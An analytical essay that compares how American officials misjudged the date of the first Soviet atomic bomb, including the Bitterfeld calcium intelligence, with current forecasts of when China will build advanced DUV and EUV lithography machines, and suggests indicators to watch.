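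Four days after his Senate testimony, Groves signed the letter in which he put the Trust's countries' share of current uranium output at 97 per cent. Very few people knew this figure, and Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to expect the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb. In Groves's letter the figure covers only current production, not low-grade deposits like those the Soviet Union later mined, although Gordin describes it as a share of the world's known uranium.

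Groves also got advice from American executives, in conversations in May and June 1945 (Houghton 2014, in *(W)Archives*). An official of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, said the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". DuPont's president estimated that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford if they already had the basic plans. Westinghouse's president thought that with captured German specialists they could have an electromagnetic enrichment plant fully running in as little as three years. Union Carbide's vice president thought a gaseous diffusion plant would take them ten years or more.

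A country needs only one of these plants to make a bomb, so the shortest estimate mattered most. The Soviet Union had both German specialists and stolen plans. An estimate of three to five years for the plant would have implied a bomb in about 1949 or 1950, but Groves became more confident in his own much longer forecast.

Some of the project's scientists expected the Soviet Union to succeed much sooner. *The Franck Report* (1945), which a committee under the physicist James Franck wrote two months before Hiroshima, argued that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years. The committee also rejected the idea of cornering uranium. Czechoslovakia's old deposits were outside Western control, and the committee thought the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, very likely had large reserves of its own. In a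 passage that Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes, the committee said other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Franck's committee | 1948–49 | At most about a year early |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | About 1951 | About 2 years late |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years late |
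| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 | About 2 years late |
| October 1946 | CIA analysts | 1950–53 | Up to 4 years late |
| July 1948 | British intelligence | By January 1951 | Up to 16 months late |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953 | Almost 4 years late |

Not all scientists predicted this accurately. Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Gordin thinks the more accurate physicists were partly lucky, since the uranium shortage and weak industry that Groves had focused on were what slowed the Soviet project most. Groves underestimated how much Stalin could speed up the project by force.

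The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb got worse over time. In December 1947 its analysts doubted that the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 most probable. In it, the CIA acknowledged that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low, so it raised the number of bombs it expected, but it did not expect the first one any sooner. It repeated the mid-1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, and again on 20 September, three weeks after it (Burr 2009).

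### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer in Berlin told the Americans that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Trucks took it to Berlin every afternoon for shipment to the Soviet Union. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* is Lowenhaupt's first-hand account of the investigation that followed.

Very pure calcium can turn uranium compounds into the metal that early reactors used as fuel. The German company Auer had used calcium this way during the war, and its chief uranium chemist, Nikolaus Riehl, was now working in the Soviet Union with his team. By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the engineer's report and added that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, purified by distillation. No ordinary industry needed that much calcium, or calcium that pure. German makers of radio tubes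 had used about 5 tons a month of much less pure calcium during the war.

The Bitterfeld plant made about 337 tons in the 21 months to the end of 1947, or 16 tons a month, and distilled only a third of it. Steury writes that it was already shipping 30 tons a month, but Lowenhaupt describes this as the amount the Soviets required. One cause of the delay was a shortage of vacuum pumps. American officials had restricted pump exports in April 1946 and stopped all shipments to the Soviet zone in 1947. Lowenhaupt doubts that anyone can say how much this slowed the Soviet programme, but thinks it forced Soviet-bloc factories to make more kinds of equipment themselves.

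The evidence kept improving. A source with access to the plant's records showed that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, the town near Moscow where Riehl worked. An American laboratory tested samples and found them pure enough for making reactor fuel. By 1948 a British agent was supplying figures for each box shipped. Engineers at Bitterfeld had also designed a matching plant for the Soviet Union that could have supplied enough calcium for 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

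In June 1947 American analysts compared this evidence with their estimate of Soviet ore. The calcium suggested that the Soviets were building two large plutonium reactors. But the analysts believed the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve, too little for such a project. They trusted the ore figures and concluded that the programme was going badly, with enough metal for only "a very small pilot reactor".

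In the spring of 1948, British and American officers planned to sabotage the Soviet reactors by adding a form of boron that absorbs neutrons to the calcium distilled at the Bitterfeld plant. But the plant stopped distilling for about a year, and the agent there refused to add as much boron as the plan required. The Soviet Union tested its bomb before the officers could try again.

### Why the analysts trusted the ore estimate

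The ore figures came largely from prewar geological surveys. A survey counts only the uranium that someone has found, so it gives a minimum for a country's reserves, but the analysts treated it as close to a maximum. Soviet planners knew far more about their own mines and were unlikely to order so much calcium for ore they never expected to have. Lowenhaupt blames "hubris" for the failure to consider this. Steury suggests that the analysts, many of them scientists, were more comfortable with hard data than with reports from agents.

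Burr writes that the CIA's analysts failed to consider the calcium. Lowenhaupt's account is more convincing, since he worked on the estimates and describes how the analysts used the calcium in them. In mid-1949 the Soviets had enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium. The analysts estimated that the Soviets had only enough ore for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most, so they assumed one large graphite reactor instead of two. In comments on that estimate, published by the National Security Archive, the State Department predicted that the Soviets would exhaust the Saxon deposits in about a year, but the deposits were still producing decades later.

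A low estimate of ore doesn't by itself explain the late date. The 514 tons of oxide contained about 436 tons of uranium, more than twice what the first two Soviet reactors held. By the analysts' figures, the Soviet Union already had enough ore for a first bomb in 1947. A shortage of reserves should have lowered their forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union could build later, but the shortage also made the analysts doubt that the whole programme was on schedule.

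The analysts also started counting from the wrong date. The United States took about 31 months to go from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first bomb test. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had just reached the reactor stage, and calculated that January 1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb. But the first Soviet reactor had been running since 25 December 1946. Counting 31 months from then gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the first Soviet test.

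The calcium orders also offered a clue to this. In November 1946 the Soviets issued purity requirements based only on theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more practical ones. At the time, Lowenhaupt and his colleagues thought the Soviets had learned what they needed from tests on a small mock-up. He later realised that they had probably learned it from the new reactor.

### Forecasts of Chinese lithography

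Forecasts for China's lithography machines are harder to judge, because few have come due and many are vague. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) collects several. It also adds a forecast for the AI Futures Project, which uses ASML's history to predict when each type of machine will enter large-scale commercial use. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* reports a forecast by Huang, who then ran Nvidia. Jo reports two conflicting forecasts, and @lithos_graphein rejects the idea that China will make good immersion machines by 2030.

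| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ASML's chief executive | China is 10–15 years behind | A distant rival reassures investors |
| March 2026 | Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030 | Sells research on the chip industry |
| June 2026 | AI Futures Project | Immersion DUV in the mid-2030s, EUV in the late 2030s | No obvious commercial interest |
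| September 2026 | Jensen Huang | Advanced Chinese machines by 2030 | Wanted to sell chips to China |
| October 2026 | Langdao Silex | Commercial EUV light source in 3–5 years | Needs funding and customers |
| October 2026 | South Korean specialists | No viable EUV machine within a decade | Work in a country whose chipmakers compete with China's |
| November 2026 | @lithos_graphein | No competitive immersion machine by 2030 | Opposes the MATCH Act |

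Forecasters with a stake in the answer may still be right, but their stake is a reason to ask for evidence. Gordin notes that in the 1940s the American Air Force expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy expected a long wait, and each had found data that suited it. The same forecast can also support opposite policies. Huang's date of 2030 helps those who think the controls are pointless, but it also helps supporters of the MATCH Act, who want to tighten the controls before China catches up.

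Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. ASML had EUV machines that one could call "pre-commercial" from 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV in commercial production until 2019. Patel could therefore be right about 2030 and the AI Futures Project right about the late 2030s. Gordin found the same problem in the Soviet forecasts, where "having the bomb" could mean anything from knowing how to build one to having a stockpile. People also kept predicting "five years" each year, so the expected date kept getting later.

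The five immersion machines planned in Shanghai for 2026 don't settle any of these forecasts. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, on how hard it is to run such a machine around the clock for a year. @lithos_graphein's argument seems to be about machines good enough for advanced factories. News of the Shanghai machines would already count against a claim that China could build no immersion machine at all by 2030.

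The Chinese 193-nanometre machine that Ahn Jin-ho recalls is a reason to distrust early announcements, but it is less useful for judging long-range forecasts. No one can check the ASML chief executive's estimate, for example, until 2034 at the earliest. Groves's forecast also did not obviously fail until the day of the Soviet test.

The American timetable for the atomic bomb predicted the Soviet test very well once the count started from the right date. A forecast for Chinese EUV could use ASML's history in the same way, but the starting date is hard to choose. The forecast would also be open to Houghton's objection to Groves's estimate, which assumed that the Soviets would do everything the American way. An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* made the comparison in its title in September 2026. ASML took 15 years from 2004 to reach commercial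 production, so the same pace would put China's at about 2041. If the Shenzhen prototype of early 2025 matched the machines ASML shipped in 2006, the date would be 2038.

China could well be faster than ASML, a company that had to find customers and prove that EUV was worth the cost. Gordin points out that no country has built a bomb more quickly than the Manhattan Project did, but that was a wartime crash programme, so its speed was harder to beat. If China took half as long as ASML, it would have EUV machines in commercial use between about 2031 and 2034. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the late 2030s is a reasonable central guess, but a date in the early 2030s would not be very surprising.

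### What to watch for in China

Calcium was a very good indicator of Soviet uranium production because the Soviets needed more of it as they made more uranium, calcium of the purity they needed had almost no other use, and Western agents could reach the factory that made it. A few Chinese purchases share some of these features.

EUV photoresist may be the closest match. A factory needs a fresh coat of it for every exposure, and without an EUV machine has little reason to buy more than samples. A sudden rise in Chinese orders from Japanese suppliers would therefore be strong evidence of regular production. But the quantities would be much smaller than at Bitterfeld. A factory making 10,000 wafers a month, with 15 EUV layers on each and 2 millilitres of photoresist per layer, would use only about 300 litres a month. Smugglers could easily hide that amount, and Chinese suppliers may eventually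 replace the Japanese ones.

The pattern of orders can matter as much as the amount. An engineer still developing a process buys small samples of many photoresists, while a factory that has settled on a process buys the same one repeatedly. The Soviets similarly settled on workable requirements for calcium once they had a reactor.

Orders for immersion photoresist are less useful, because Chinese factories already use it on ASML's machines. Orders for optics are also less useful, because China makes more of its own lenses and mirrors and outsiders may never see the orders. Foreign purchases of special glass or of machines for polishing and measuring mirrors would be easier to see. A single purchase might be for research, but a factory would need to buy repeatedly only if it was making many sets of optics.

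The most direct test for immersion machines would be to compare the number of wafers a factory makes with the number of exposures its foreign machines have done. If each advanced wafer needs 60 immersion exposures, as assumed earlier, 60,000 wafers a month need 3.6 million. If ASML's machines in those factories had done only 2.7 million, other machines must have done the remaining 900,000. That is about what 25 of Aishengna's machines could do in a month at 50 exposures an hour each. The difference would be too small to notice across all of China's factories, so the comparison has to be done one factory at a time.

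ASML may already have much of this information, since it collects data from its machines. There is no public evidence that it shares the data with governments. If the MATCH Act ended servicing, ASML would probably lose access to much of the data, and the United States would lose a possible way to tell whether the ban was working. British intelligence had a similar worry at Bitterfeld, and asked the Americans to stay away from the plant for fear that their clumsiness would expose its agent.

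Orders for spare parts are harder to interpret. A Chinese factory might buy more parts because it is using its machines more, because it expects a ban, or because someone is taking the parts to copy. Orders could fall because Chinese suppliers have replaced ASML or because the machines are idle. The types of parts ordered would be better evidence than the quantity. For instance, a factory has little use for a complete spare lens unless it has had an accident or wants to study one.

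Engineers can also open finished chips, as Ahmad and Wagner did with Huawei's phone processor. Repeated immersion exposures tend to leave small differences in the spacing of the lines, so very fine, irregular wiring without those differences would suggest EUV. It would be much harder to tell a chip printed on a Chinese immersion machine from one printed on ASML's. This evidence also comes late, because an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make and might not reach a laboratory until a year after the production line started.

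The most convincing evidence that Chinese immersion machines work would be repeat orders. SMIC or CXMT might take a first machine because of government pressure or fear of an American ban. But a chipmaker that has run one for a year and then orders ten more, while it can still buy from ASML, probably thinks it works. If that happens by the end of 2027, estimates that put large-scale use in the mid-2030s will look too late. If the 20 machines planned for that year are still only being tested, an estimate of 2030 will look too early.

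### Seeing more, and exaggerating more

Today's analysts can see much more than those of 1948. The CIA had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and the letters German scientists there sent to their families were heavily censored. *Mission to Birch Woods* describes a proposal, made only after the Soviet test, to photograph the nuclear sites in the Urals from a bomber that would take off from Iran and ditch beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Now satellites can photograph a chip factory under construction, journalists can find a toolmaker's shareholders in corporate records, and analysts can buy a Huawei phone and examine its chips.

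Satellite images can't show how many chips on a wafer work, and Chinese engineers in Shenzhen use false names. The people who know the most, at ASML, Huawei and SMIC, have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Unlike analysts in 1948, who had too little information, today's analysts get a great deal of it from people who want to influence policy.

This makes China's progress easier to exaggerate than the Soviet Union's was. Ahn suggests that Chinese announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that restrictions are useless. The Soviets did something similar in November 1947, when the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". They had no bomb then, and they did not announce their first test two years later.

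Soon after the Soviet test, American analysts began to overestimate Soviet capabilities. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet bombers could already drop atomic weapons on the north-western United States. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951 and didn't make them in quantity until 1953.

People could make the same mistake about China's first working EUV chip. It would prove that the Shenzhen machine can print, as the 1949 test proved that the Soviet design worked, but it would not show how many good chips China could make in a year. Investors have already reacted strongly to weaker evidence. ASML's American shares closed 5.8 per cent lower on the day The Information reported on a few untested immersion machines.
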